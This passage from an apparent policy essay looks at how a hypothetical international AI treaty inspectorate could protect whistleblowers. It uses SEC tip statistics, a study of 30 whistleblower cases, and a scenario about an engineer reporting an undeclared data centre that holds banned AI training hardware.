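The official could perhaps watch through a window, out of earshot, to see whether anyone used force or handed over a document. That would not stop an interviewer from offering the researcher a job. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that hides a computer screen from both representatives. A similar arrangement could let the official hear every question while the researcher marked the answers out of sight. This would protect a yes or no better than an explanation, and the official would still learn what had been asked.

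### Dozens of staff, thousands of tips

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases randomly selected from lists of well-known whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. Their study is mainly about what makes people come forward. They rely on the SEC's example for how an office should handle the resulting tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. According to a 2023 account, 30 to 50 staff sifted its tips.

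That is roughly two to four tips per employee every working day. If the office gave every tip three days of identical follow-up, to avoid showing which ones interested it, the SEC would need more than 300 analysts. An AI inspectorate would probably hear from far fewer people, but a hostile state could send it thousands of plausible tips, and an anonymous channel could not reject them by sender.

Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter little as long as few of them succeed. This makes sense for a regulator that can examine a tip and quietly drop it. A treaty inspectorate with 20 inspections a year has less room for error, because a false tip that led to a visit would use up one of the 20 even if the inspectors cleared the host.

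The cases also suggest that a whistleblower's earlier internal complaint could expose them as the inspectorate's source. Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their own organisation, while at least 83 per cent took their final report outside it. An employer that received an internal complaint in March could easily guess the source when inspectors arrived in June. An inspectorate could ask informants whether they had already complained to anyone, and choose its questions and timing accordingly.

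Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it, including Reality Winner. These figures probably understate how often anonymity works, since a whistleblower who stays hidden is less likely to become famous. At least 40 per cent doubted that anybody would act on their report, which is a serious concern for an inspectorate that answers every tip with the same form letter.

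### A tip about an undeclared data centre

Suppose a cooling engineer in a member state works at a former aluminium smelter that its owner describes as a warehouse. She has helped install cooling for 4,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips could complete a training run above the banned threshold in a little over a week. About 60 people know that the building contains computers, and 12 know the details of the cooling system.

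She has to decide whom to tell. She does not work for an AI laboratory, so she is unlikely to be on a list for scheduled visits, although Baker and colleagues include construction and maintenance staff among those who would know about a hidden data centre. Her government's reporting channel might be the fastest if the owner is acting alone and the police can raid the building that night. If the government is behind the project, using that channel would expose her to the people she is reporting. She does not know which is true, so she sends an anonymous tip to the inspectorate through Tor.

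The web version of *Article X* would let analysts start checking a whistleblower's report without contacting her government. They could look for a warm roof in satellite images, compare the building's electricity use with that of a warehouse, and search chip sales for missing deliveries. The draft sets no deadline for this work, and each extra week would give the building's owner time for roughly one more banned training run.

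The Council then has to vote. Its members need some evidence, but the draft does not specify whether they would see the tip, and one of them may be friendly with the accused. The inspectorate would do best to show them the satellite images and leave out any mention of the cooling system. If a majority agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the building.

In that time the owner could erase the records of what the chips had done. Removing about 500 heavy servers while inspectors searched the lorries would be much harder. The inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a banned model, because having more than 16 such chips outside a monitored facility is itself a violation. In their report, they could cite the chips they had counted and omit the engineer's tip.

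The whistleblower's safety would depend partly on what the inspectors did inside. If they entered by the main door and counted servers, the host would have to consider 60 possible sources, and also that a satellite might have found the site. If they walked straight to a valve she had described, the host would have only 12 possible sources to consider. Asylum might save her, but leaving the country that week would also draw attention to her.

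The paper version would change the outcome at the first step, because the technical body would pass her tip to Washington and Beijing, and both would have to approve the inspection. If the smelter were in China, the Chinese government could read the tip, look for its author and veto the visit. The American government could do the same if the smelter were in Ohio. In either country, the engineer might be safer giving her evidence directly to the rival government, which could report the smelter's location without repeating her words. The treaty would protect her for doing so, but her own security service would see a citizen secretly handing information to a foreign power.
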